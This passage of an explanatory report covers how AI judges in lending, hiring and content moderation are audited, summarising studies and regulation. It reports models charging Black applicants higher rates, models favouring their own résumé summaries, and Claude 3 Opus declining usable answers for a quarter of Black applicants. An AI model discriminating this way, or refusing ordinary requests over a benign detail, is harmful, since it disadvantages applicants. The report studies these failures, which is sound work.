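extra points for an equal chance of approval. GPT-4 Turbo also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants, equivalent to about 30 credit-score points.

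Across eight models, the average gap was about 52 points for approval and 24 for interest rates (the paper's introduction gives 22). These were leading models in April 2024, from the Claude 3, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. All are now far out of date, so little can be inferred from these gaps about current models, but the design would work just as well on them.

The models also differed in overall strictness. On the same kind of applications, the 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 58% and the two Llama 3 models approved 99–100%. Because the Llama models refused almost nobody, they had little racial gap in refusals. But they still recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, as all eight models did, and an auditor who compared only approval rates would have missed this.

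Claude 3 Opus also treated applicants unequally by giving a usable answer for nearly every white applicant but only 74% of Black applicants. When it failed to give one, it was often because it objected to the mention of race. A lender that sent unanswered cases to a slower manual review would make Black applicants wait longer.

The gaps were largest for people with weak applications. At a credit score of 654, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap was 13.3 percentage points. On an average loan, the higher rate it recommended would also have cost a Black borrower about $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years.

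Unlike the models in the German study, GPT-4 Turbo showed some competence. Bowen and colleagues gave it 1,000 approved loans with the borrowers' real credit scores and no mention of race. The interest rates it recommended tracked those of real lenders and predicted late payments better than the lenders' rates did. Once the researchers accounted for credit score, the model's rates added little to the prediction, so most of its ability came from the score.

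When the researchers disclosed the borrowers' actual race, the same model charged Black borrowers more, even after they adjusted for credit score, debt and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The slides for a talk of the same title by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report a penalty of 0.43 percentage points. Real lenders showed no significant gap after the same adjustments, and Black and white borrowers had similar rates of late payment. Bowen and colleagues infer that the penalty probably wouldn't have maximised profit. However, the estimated difference in late payments is 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of 4.2, so the true difference could be several points in either direction.

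The model gave no risk estimates, so the penalty could reflect a mistaken belief about Black borrowers' risk rather than its values. A lender would need to fix the problem in either case, because US lenders are not allowed to use race in these decisions.

The easiest fix Bowen and colleagues tried was to add a sentence telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias". This removed the approval gap and reduced the interest-rate gap by about 60%, from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. Telling the model to comply with fair-lending law reduced the approval gap by only about 70% and the interest-rate gap by only about 30%.

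The "no bias" sentence also lowered the average rate for white applicants by 0.11 percentage points and slightly reduced the effect of credit score on the rate. A lender that adds a sentence about fairness should therefore check how the model prices risk as well as how it treats each group.

Leaving race out of the file doesn't fully solve the problem. When files had distinctively Black names instead of a stated race, approval rates were 1.3 percentage points lower and interest rates were 0.10 points higher. Naming the city with a state's largest share of Black residents, rather than its smallest, raised interest rates by 0.06 points. Names and cities might be associated with other things that affect risk, so these smaller gaps are harder to interpret than the gap for race itself.

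### When loan officers overrule the AI

Interest rates and refusals were also linked at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI system made all of the company's decisions from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the system couldn't charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults. It refused so many applicants that the company struggled to grow. The refusal rule predicts this, because a smaller margin on good loans means a lower cutoff.

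The company responded by hiring loan officers to make the final decisions. An officer sees the AI system's recommendation and then meets the applicant online for about half an hour. Chen and colleagues analysed about 18,500 loans that officers approved in 2024. The AI system had recommended refusing 61% of them. It suggested terms even in those cases, so the researchers could compare its terms with the officers' terms.

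| Average per loan | AI recommendation | Loan officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit (yuan) | 13,377 (estimated) | 13,153 |

When the officers departed from the AI system's terms, they reduced profit by an average of 0.5% of the amount lent. But the median effect was close to zero, and the departures increased profit on 52% of the loans. A small number of very large losses pulled the average down.

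Officers did better when they used information that the AI system lacked. Their departures from its judgments were more profitable when their notes mentioned a family's willingness to help with repayments, explained a lawsuit, or described the business's suppliers and customers. For example, one applicant had a pending court case but was the plaintiff.

Officers did worse when they came from the same town as the borrower, which reduced the profit from their departures by about one percentage point. They also did worse when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and in the last working hour on Fridays. The largest reduction, about 1.4 points, was for borrowers who also had loans from other institutions. The reductions were smaller for unfamiliar industries and during busy hours. Officers were not randomly assigned to these conditions, so other differences between the loans may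 explain part of the pattern.

Most of these departures are poor evidence of value divergence. An officer who knows why an applicant is in court has better information, and one who struggles with an unfamiliar industry probably misjudges the risk. Favouring people from one's home town is more like a difference in priorities, though not one the company would want. The company's incentives also mattered. In July 2024, it began evaluating officers with equal weight on how many loans they approved and how many of those defaulted. After that, home-town ties were associated with smaller losses and complicated applications with larger ones.

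The 0.5% figure doesn't show that the company should have followed the AI system. Chen and colleagues had to estimate the profit under the AI system's terms by assuming that borrowers would have drawn and repaid the smaller loan in proportion. The estimate also credits the AI system with profit on the 61% of loans it would have refused, often at interest rates that the borrowers might have rejected. When the researchers tried a more realistic interest rate for these loans, their conclusions about when officers gain or lose profit stayed the same. They couldn't include applicants whom the officers refused, so the problem of selective labels applies here too.

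Profit also leaves out much of what the officers' decisions changed. More than 11,000 of the loans went to businesses that the AI system would have turned away, and the profit figure does not count that access as a benefit in itself. The lower interest rates count only as lost income for the lender, although they saved the borrowers money. The figure also leaves out the harm to a business owner who defaults on a larger loan, and the unfairness to an applicant who pays more because the officer comes from a different place than they do.

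### What US rules require lenders to check

US lenders have to check for discrimination, and bank regulators expect them to check whether their models work. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) lists four laws as the basis of fair-lending regulation. The Fair Housing Act bans discrimination in mortgages and housing, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans it in all credit, including business loans. The other two are the Community Reinvestment Act and the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, which is the source of the data Bowen and colleagues used.

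Discrimination can take two forms. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. An auditor can test for it as Bowen and colleagues did, by changing only the applicant's race. *Disparate impact* means that a seemingly neutral rule has worse effects on a protected group. To find it, a lender has to compare results, such as approval rates, between groups.

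The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements ECOA, effective 21 July 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains. The agency had already stopped looking for disparate impact when it supervised lenders, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

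Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. In the first, the plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent legal authority (NFHA, 2026). They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments will continue into January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Civil rights and community groups filed the second lawsuit on 29 October, according to Rouzer's (2026) announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The rule therefore remains in force in December 2026.

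Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) warns lenders not to stop measuring disparate impact, because they can still be liable for it under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The change to Regulation B matters most for non-housing loans, such as the carpenter's. Outsiders will have to wait for better data on business loans, since the first deadline for lenders to comply with a separate data-collection rule is now 1 January 2028, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules*.

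Enforcement can change lenders' decisions. In *Enforcing Fair Lending*, Maury, Suher and Zhang (2026) studied US fair-lending cases from 1991 to 2023. Lenders that settled claims of discrimination against Black borrowers refused significantly fewer Black applicants afterward, and so did some other banks in the same cities.

Checks on the models themselves follow the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other bank regulators. The guidance advises banks to test a model before using it, compare its outputs with what later happens and keep monitoring it. It isn't enforceable and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI, including language models that judge loan applications, but the regulators still expect banks to choose their own suitable controls for such systems.

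A lender could pass all of these checks with almost any cutoff. If DeepSeek-v3.2 had approved 5.5% of every protected group and GPT-5.4-mini had approved 68% of every group, comparing the groups would have revealed no problem with either model. Validation would catch their poor predictions, but a model that predicts default well would pass whether the bank refused everyone above a 10% predicted risk of default or a 20% one, because the cutoff doesn't affect how good the predictions are.

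The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Losing customers fits that definition, but the bank has no record of what they would have repaid. The harm to a creditworthy person who can't get a loan fits it only if it also costs the bank money. The checks could also miss a model refusing more self-employed people and fewer people with old missed payments, if the default rate and each protected group's approval rate stayed the same.

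The guidance allows a better check, because it says that sound model development follows the bank's own policy. But until the carpenter's bank says how many good borrowers it is willing to refuse to avoid one default, a validator can't test whether the AI judge's cutoff is right.

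## Hiring audits that check selection rates but not priorities

Employers seldom have as clear a test of their shortlists as lenders, who eventually learn which borrowers repaid. One recruiter may look for long experience and another for promise, and both can defend the people they pick. The audits that regulators require compare how often a hiring tool selects people from different groups, but they don't examine whether the tool favors long experience or promise.

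### The impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 was the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). It has applied since July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, as Mayuga (2025), who heads the city agency that enforces the law, told a city council committee. The auditor must be independent and has to calculate one main number:

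impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. In an example from the *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York, a tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

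The city's audit rule sets no minimum ratio. In a second official example, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. The rule requires auditors to report that figure but doesn't require them to ask what the tool counts as a good fit. Under the *four-fifths rule* in federal guidance, a ratio below 0.8 can lead to an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant.

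Local Law 144 remains in effect, but in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still check selection rates rather than priorities.

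### Equal ratios, different shortlists

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and their experience is unrelated to how well they write. One screener shortlists the 20% of each group with the most relevant experience, and another shortlists the 20% of each group with the best-written applications.

| Experience screener | Writing screener | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| shortlists | shortlists | 20 | 20 |
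| shortlists | rejects | 80 | 80 |
| rejects | shortlists | 80 | 80 |
| rejects | rejects | 320 | 320 |

Both screeners have an impact ratio of 0.20 / 0.20 = 1.0, the best possible. But their 200-person shortlists share only 40 names, and for 320 applicants the outcome depends on which screener the employer bought. Even if experience and writing quality followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, the two lists would share only about 87 names.

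An agreement score would reveal this difference. The screeners agree on 680 of the 1,000 applicants, the number expected by chance, so Cohen's kappa is 0. Local Law 144 doesn't require that comparison, and the employer would first have to decide whose shortlist to use as the reference. That choice depends partly on which applicants would do the job better, which is a factual question, and partly on what the employer means by "better", such as fewer mistakes in the first month or clearer reports to clients.

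A tool's priorities affect the impact ratio only when groups differ on the criterion in question. If the women in this pool had less experience because more of them had taken career breaks, a screener that ranked everyone together by experience would have a lower ratio. The auditor would see the gap but would not see that ranking by experience had caused it.

### One vendor and 1,746 positions

Pooling results from different jobs can hide even the group differences that the ratio is supposed to find. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online games made by the company pymetrics, which used the results to recommend or reject them.

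Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of the positions with enough data failed the four-fifths rule for Black applicants and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Bana, who compares this to a model that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. The city's official example also pools data from several employers, so an auditor who followed it could miss the problem.

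The employer influenced the pymetrics screener's priorities mainly by choosing at least 50 current employees as examples. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how these employees played its games from how random people in its database played them. A firm that chose its top sellers could get a different screener from one that chose its longest-serving staff, and that choice would not be visible in the selection-rate ratio for one position or for all positions.

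Bommasani and colleagues showed that selection rates were unequal. Because they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, they couldn't determine whether a model predicted performance badly or accurately followed an employer's unusual priorities.

Employers that rely on the same vendor can also repeat the same judgment. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendations, which is more than independent decisions would produce. In an earlier field experiment with about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, rejections were close to independent. Part of the difference may arise because an applicant's game results are reused for 330 days, so one bad session could count against them many times.

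### What a model wanted in a freelancer

A factorial audit can measure the priorities that the impact ratio misses. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) built one in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, using data on a European freelance marketplace. They created 10,800 profiles of software developers in France and 16 project briefs, with each set covering every possible combination of its features. They then asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model used on the marketplace, to score the probability of hiring for all 172,800 pairs on a 10-point scale.

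A weighted sum of the features explained 90% of the variation in the scores. A more flexible method that allows features to interact explained 93%, so the simple sum describes the model's behaviour well. Random variation wasn't a serious problem, since only 2.5% of pairs received different scores when the researchers repeated the request.

The weights below are changes from a strong reference profile, a European man who matched the brief and had a good reputation on the platform.

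| Change to the profile | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience when the brief requires five | −2.25 |
| No completed projects, ratings or badge | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's offer | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Wants remote work when the brief requires on-site work | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| European female name | +0.002 (not significant) |
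| Arabic male name | +0.001 (not significant) |

We can use these numbers to predict how the model would decide when the criteria conflict. Together, having the wrong skills and no reputation lower a developer's score by about 1.9 points, which is less than inexperience does. The model would therefore tend to rate an experienced developer with neither the right skills nor a record on the platform above a beginner with both. A client who needs those particular skills might choose the beginner.

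The weights reflect more than values. Hoffmann and colleagues asked Gemini for the probability of hiring, so it may have been predicting what clients would do, or whether the freelancer would accept. Some penalties look like doubtful inferences. Gemini marked down freelancers who charged less than the client had offered, and explained in one case that a low rate "may indicate limited experience". But every profile stated the freelancer's years of experience, and the penalty remained when experience was the same. A low rate could still indicate poor work, but an employer would need evidence of that before accepting the penalty.

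The average effects of names were tiny, but some weights differed between groups. An Arabic name lowered the score of the reference profile by 0.026 points. It also increased the penalty for having no reputation by 0.068 and reduced the penalty for inexperience by 0.071. Compared with a European man with the same profile, a man with an Arabic name would score about 0.09 points lower if both had no reputation, but about 0.05 points higher if both were inexperienced. For women, the model gave more weight to experience in the client's industry and a smaller penalty for a lack of experience overall.

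These differences are small compared with the scores' standard deviation of 1.3, so they would matter mainly to freelancers close to a cutoff. They can also cancel out, so the model could reward different things in each group and still select both at the same rate. Neither the average name effect nor an impact ratio would reveal this. Names and education had more influence when Hoffmann and colleagues asked the model to rank profiles side by side, so an auditor should use the same kind of request as the employer.

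Hoffmann and colleagues measured one model's priorities but tested no human recruiters, so their experiment doesn't establish that those priorities differ from anyone else's. They propose giving recruiters the same made-up profiles and promising to recommend real freelancers afterwards who match the preferences they reveal. That would give recruiters a reason to answer honestly, and an auditor could then compare their priorities directly with the model's.

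### Identical résumés with different names

In a correspondence audit, researchers send employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then record which ones get a reply. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this with 14 language models instead of employers. They took 6,007 real US job postings, created roughly four pairs of candidates for each, and asked every model whether to call each candidate.

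GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose candidates with distinctively white names 2.12 percentage points more often than candidates with distinctively Black names. Out of 24,024 pairs, it chose only the white-named candidate in 953 and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is the difference between those two counts divided by the total number of pairs. In the other 94% of pairs, both candidates got the same answer, so those pairs contributed nothing to the gap.

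None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, although two of those results are weak once we allow for the number of models tested. The largest racial gap was 3.01 points, for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the newest, had no significant gap by race or gender. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points.

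For comparison, the earlier field experiment at 108 companies found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white names. Gao and colleagues followed its method, but their models made a quick yes-or-no decision from a structured file, without any of the other steps in a company's hiring process. The figures show that some models are no longer biased in the same direction as employers. They don't measure how a company using one of those models would treat real applicants.

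Gao and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that developers' efforts to make models behave well pushed some of them past neutrality. The gap is an artefact, because the rest of the file was identical and race should have had no effect. As with the mortgage decisions, the gap could come from a preference for a group or from a belief about how well its members would perform, but an employer would have to fix it either way.

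The impact ratio is too coarse to catch gaps of this size. If a tool selected 20% of the group it favoured, a gap of 3.01 points would give the other group a ratio of 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. A paired test is more sensitive because the two candidates differ only in name.

### Résumés written by the model that judges them

Another advantage is unrelated to the groups that Local Law 144 covers. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were common. They had several models rewrite only the summary at the top, using the facts in the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original, without seeing who wrote either.

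Xu and colleagues found a self-preference of 67% to 82% for the major models after adjusting for text features such as length, vocabulary and tone. This measure is the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the other one, so a model at 82% chooses its own about 91% of the time. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

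The summaries described the same person, so this can't be a preference for better qualifications, but it could be a preference for better writing, which some employers value. Xu and colleagues addressed this by making statistical adjustments and by asking 18 people to judge the quality of a sample of summaries. The adjustments depend on how accurately the underlying measures capture quality.

"Self-preference" may also be too narrow a name for some of these results. GPT-4o strongly preferred its own summaries to human ones, but did not consistently prefer them to other models' summaries. That looks more like a general preference for AI-written prose. DeepSeek-V3 did prefer its own text to that of other models, by 69% against Llama 3.3 and 28% against GPT-4o, which is harder to explain that way.

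For most jobs, either preference is an artefact. Having the right model write three sentences doesn't make someone a better accountant, and an employer that valued polished summaries would presumably want to reward people who can write them. Telling the model to ignore a résumé's origin, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the preference for AI text over human text by 17% to 63%. The models tested were all older, so an employer would have to repeat the test on its own system. The preferences would affect an impact ratio only if, say, men and women used the favoured model at different rates.

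### Order, cutoffs and missing qualifications

Errors are easier to recognise when the researcher knows which résumé is stronger. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, created 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. For each job, they began with a candidate who had every required qualification, then removed up to three of these or added up to three preferred ones. Fifteen experts reviewed the job descriptions and the intended order of the résumés, with an average agreement of 81%. Four open-weight models, whose developers publish them for others to run, then judged the résumés in six ways.

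All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. This is an artefact, since no employer wants the order of résumés to affect who is hired.

The models' scores were also hard to compare. For each model, Roy and colleagues looked for the score out of 100 that best separated the résumés it would shortlist from those it would reject.

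| Model | Best cutoff | Match with its own yes-or-no decisions |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 53 | 91.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56 | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 78.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73 | 79.9% |

The match is measured by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of shortlisted résumés classified correctly and the share of rejected résumés classified correctly. An employer that set a pass mark of 60 for all four models would apply four different standards. But MiniMax-M3's cutoff of 53 doesn't prove that it is more lenient than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose cutoff is 73, because MiniMax-M3 may give lower scores for the same quality. An auditor can treat the uneven scales as an artefact unless the models also shortlist different people.

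MiniMax-M3 accepted some clearly weaker candidates. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a résumé for a software engineering job, the model's average score for it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the résumé every time. Much of this apparent generosity may be a failure to detect the missing qualifications, which is an error and not a difference in standards. When asked to check the résumés for particular qualifications, MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the removals, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Where it detected a removal and shortlisted the candidate anyway, it departed from the employer's written requirements, and an auditor could count that as a difference in standards.

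Auditors can also learn more about a model's priorities from scores than from yes-or-no decisions. Roy and colleagues detected unequal weights on the required qualifications in 39 of 56 combinations of model and job when they used scores, but in only 15 when they used decisions. An auditor who wants to know a screener's weights should therefore ask it for scores, even if the employer uses only its decisions, and then check that the scores and decisions are consistent.

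Names made no significant difference overall, but individual scores could still differ widely. For example, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same weakened résumé 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". Roy and colleagues found gaps in both directions and picked them out afterwards, so these gaps are better evidence of unstable scoring than of a preference for one caste.

### Recruiters and later performance

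To find out whether models and recruiters value different things, researchers need both to assess the same candidates. *Signal or Noise?* (Varshney and Ganuthula, 2025) compared Claude, GPT and Gemini with three human recruitment experts and found consistently significant differences in their scores. Three experts are too few to represent recruiters, and a difference in average scores could come from differences in strictness or priorities, or from a misread résumé.

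In *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching*, Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with people's for 736 résumés submitted to actual job openings. Using real applications makes the comparison more realistic, but they have the same drawback as past loan files, because their features tend to occur together. The recruiter experiment that Hoffmann and colleagues propose would avoid this problem.

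Recruiters can be wrong too. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) criticises evaluations that rely on agreement with human ratings or on overlap with people a company has already hired. It instead uses pairs of résumés with a clear right answer, much as Roy and colleagues do. Such pairs can test an AI judge's competence but not its priorities.

Field experiments can help separate the stages of hiring. In one described by Chicago Booth, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. People assessed every interview and made every hiring decision, so the experiment can show whether an AI system gathers useful information, but not how it would weigh that information if it chose whom to hire.

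Later performance gives an employer something closer to the lender's repayment records. Roy and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman and others that linked managers overruling a job test's recommendations to shorter employee tenure. Those decisions were probably errors if the managers wanted people who would stay, but tenure is the wrong measure if they wanted something else, such as excellent work for a year. Employers also face selective labels, because they never see how long rejected applicants would have stayed.

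## Content moderation and the average error rate

Nothing that happens later can prove that a platform was right to remove a sarcastic post about immigrants, whereas an employer eventually sees how its new staff perform. Moderators can err by leaving up a post that breaks the rules, which may hurt other people, or by removing one that doesn't, which silences someone without good reason. They can make fewer mistakes of one kind by accepting more of the other. An average error rate combines both kinds, so it can fall even as a platform removes more legitimate speech.

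### Meta's new reviewers

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of the work of enforcing its rules on Facebook and Instagram over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the systems use large language models and reduce Meta's need for human moderators from contractors such as Accenture. Meta reported that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It also reported that they stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught, and that they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages.

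The rules stayed the same. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only once it consistently does better than current methods. But two judges can apply the same rule with different cutoffs. A ban on praising terrorists, for example, leaves a judge to decide how sure to be that a post is praise and not irony before removing it. A new system can therefore change the tradeoff between removing acceptable posts and missing banned ones under the same rules.

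*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by late June. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, describes this as half of all requests for human review. Meta wanted AI to handle 90% of these tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. The models had learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals, so they may have picked up some of those reviewers' tradeoffs.

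In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess", according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said that the AI systems handle nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts they shouldn't, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more actual violations. The Financial Times had already reported both figures, along with complaints from inside Meta that the company had too few measures of how well the systems performed. Meta rejects those complaints.

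There is little outside evidence. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate was about six times higher in 2026. But the group can count only the takedowns it hears about, and the totals don't show how many were wrong or whether an AI system was responsible.

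### What 13% fewer mistakes could mean

Meta and its employees could both be right, as an example shows in which every number except the 10% is invented. Suppose human reviewers find 7,000 of 10,000 posts that break the rules and wrongly remove 1,000 legitimate posts. An AI system that finds 10% more violations finds 7,700. How many legitimate posts it wrongly removes depends on what Meta counts as a mistake.

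| | Human reviewers | AI, if only wrong removals are mistakes | AI, if all errors are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 7,000 | 7,700 | 7,700 |
| Violations missed | 3,000 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| Legitimate posts removed | 1,000 | 870 | 1,180 |
| All errors | 4,000 | 3,170 | 3,480 |

In the middle column, the AI system makes fewer errors of both kinds than people do. In the last column, it removes 18% more legitimate posts than people do, even though it makes 13% fewer errors in total. Meta probably means the case in the middle column, because it promised fewer "over-enforcement mistakes" in its March announcement, but its November statement is compatible with either.

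Even if Meta means wrong removals, the average can conceal a decline in some languages.

| Legitimate posts removed | Human reviewers | AI system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 570 | −29% |
| Other languages | 200 | 300 | +50% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **870** | **−13%** |

An employee who works on Turkish posts would see the service getting worse, while an executive who reads only the total would see it improving. To settle the matter, Meta would have to publish wrong removals and missed violations separately for each language, with people and the AI system judging the same posts. If the AI system removed 50% more legitimate Turkish posts than people did but also found many more violations, it would probably be applying a stricter cutoff. If it found no more violations, it would be worse at reading Turkish.

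Meta would also have to separate the results by policy. The tests it described in March covered scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, where the main difficulty is recognising a trick. The employees' complaints about nuance matter more for rules on hate speech or praise of violence. If scams make up most of the test, an improvement there could outweigh a decline everywhere else.

Meta's most experienced reviewers also define what counts as a mistake, so the check will be weakest in languages where Meta has few of them. Independent speakers of each language could label a random sample of posts without seeing what the AI system decided. Successful appeals are a poor substitute for these labels, because people appeal less when appealing is difficult, and an author's appeal can't reveal a harmful post that the system left up.

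### Reacting to the wrong things, or too strongly

An AI judge that disagrees with people about hate speech may be reacting to the wrong features of a post, or to the right ones too strongly or too weakly. *Moral Orientation and Calibration* (Chun, 2026), a workshop poster at the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a way to distinguish the two.

Chun took 3,032 English comments from a hate speech dataset in which people had rated severity, and had forty language models rate them from −5 (strongly harmful to the group concerned) to +5 (strongly supportive). Chun also measured how closely each comment related to six moral concerns, such as care, equality and purity, from a psychological theory of moral judgement. Each of 50 categories of target then has two vectors, or lists of numbers, with one weight per concern. The weights in *R* predict how severe people find a comment,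 and those in *C* show how much each concern counts in the model's ratings.

The first formula compares the directions of the two vectors:

direction match = ½ × (1 + R·C / (‖R‖ ‖C‖))

The fraction is the cosine similarity that Weller and Barkett used for court decisions. Adding 1 and halving the result puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The second formula measures how far apart the weights are on a typical concern:

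strength mismatch = √( Σ(Cₖ − Rₖ)² / 6 )

Cₖ and Rₖ are the two weights on concern *k*. Together, the measures give four types of judge.

| Direction match | Strength mismatch | Chun's name | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Aligned | Right concerns, right strength |
| High | High | Calibration gap | Right concerns, wrong strength |
| Low | Low | Orientation gap | Wrong concerns, though the overall scores may look normal |
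| Low | High | Misaligned | Wrong concerns, wrong strength |

The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A platform can correct a calibration gap by rescaling the model's scores, but for an orientation gap Chun recommends further training or more evidence about the category. Of the 13 models that looked aligned in a typical category, 12 had an orientation gap in at least one category. This is less alarming given that each model had up to 50 chances to fail and that Chun marks only seven such gaps among the closed models, mostly in political categories.

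The second formula, however, measures differences in direction as well as strength. Suppose people's ratings have a weight of 0.4 on care, 0.2 on equality and 0 on the other four concerns. A judge that doubles both weights has a perfect direction match of 1 and a strength mismatch of 0.18. A judge that gives purity a weight of 0.2 and ignores everything else has a direction match of 0.5 and a strength mismatch of 0.20. The second judge's problem is its choice of concerns, yet it gets the larger strength mismatch. A judge can have a poor direction match and a very small strength mismatch only if both sets of weights are small, so that the six concerns barely predict the people's ratings or the judge's.

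Like cosine similarity on its own, the two formulas don't measure overall strictness.

Chun also compared the models with individual human raters. People whose direction match was 0.1 higher tended to have a strength mismatch about 0.13 lower. Among models, the mismatch was only about 0.03 lower. Chun concludes that direction and strength go together in people but are more separable in models. This may be because people learn both through the same social experience, whereas models learn moral concepts in one stage of training and how strongly to respond in another.

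The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. A straight line accounts for 56% of the variation in strength mismatch among people and 76% among models, so by this standard the two measures are more closely linked in models. Random error in one person's ratings could also worsen both measures and make the human slope steeper. Chun hasn't tested the poster's explanation in terms of training.

### Disputed posts on Reddit

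Severity ratings don't record whether anyone decided to remove something. Reddit, where volunteers do most of the moderating, has records of actual decisions, including those that moderators disagreed on. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators took opposite actions on it, and about one in seven actions were part of a disputed case.

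In most of these disputes, a person was correcting a simple bot. In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a person acted last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. One bot deleted a harmless comment about body fat because it contained the word "europoor", which was on a list of racist terms. Mistakes like this come from the keyword filter's incompetence, so an auditor can't learn anything about values from them. An auditor looking for conflict cases would do better to start with posts on which human moderators disagreed with each other.

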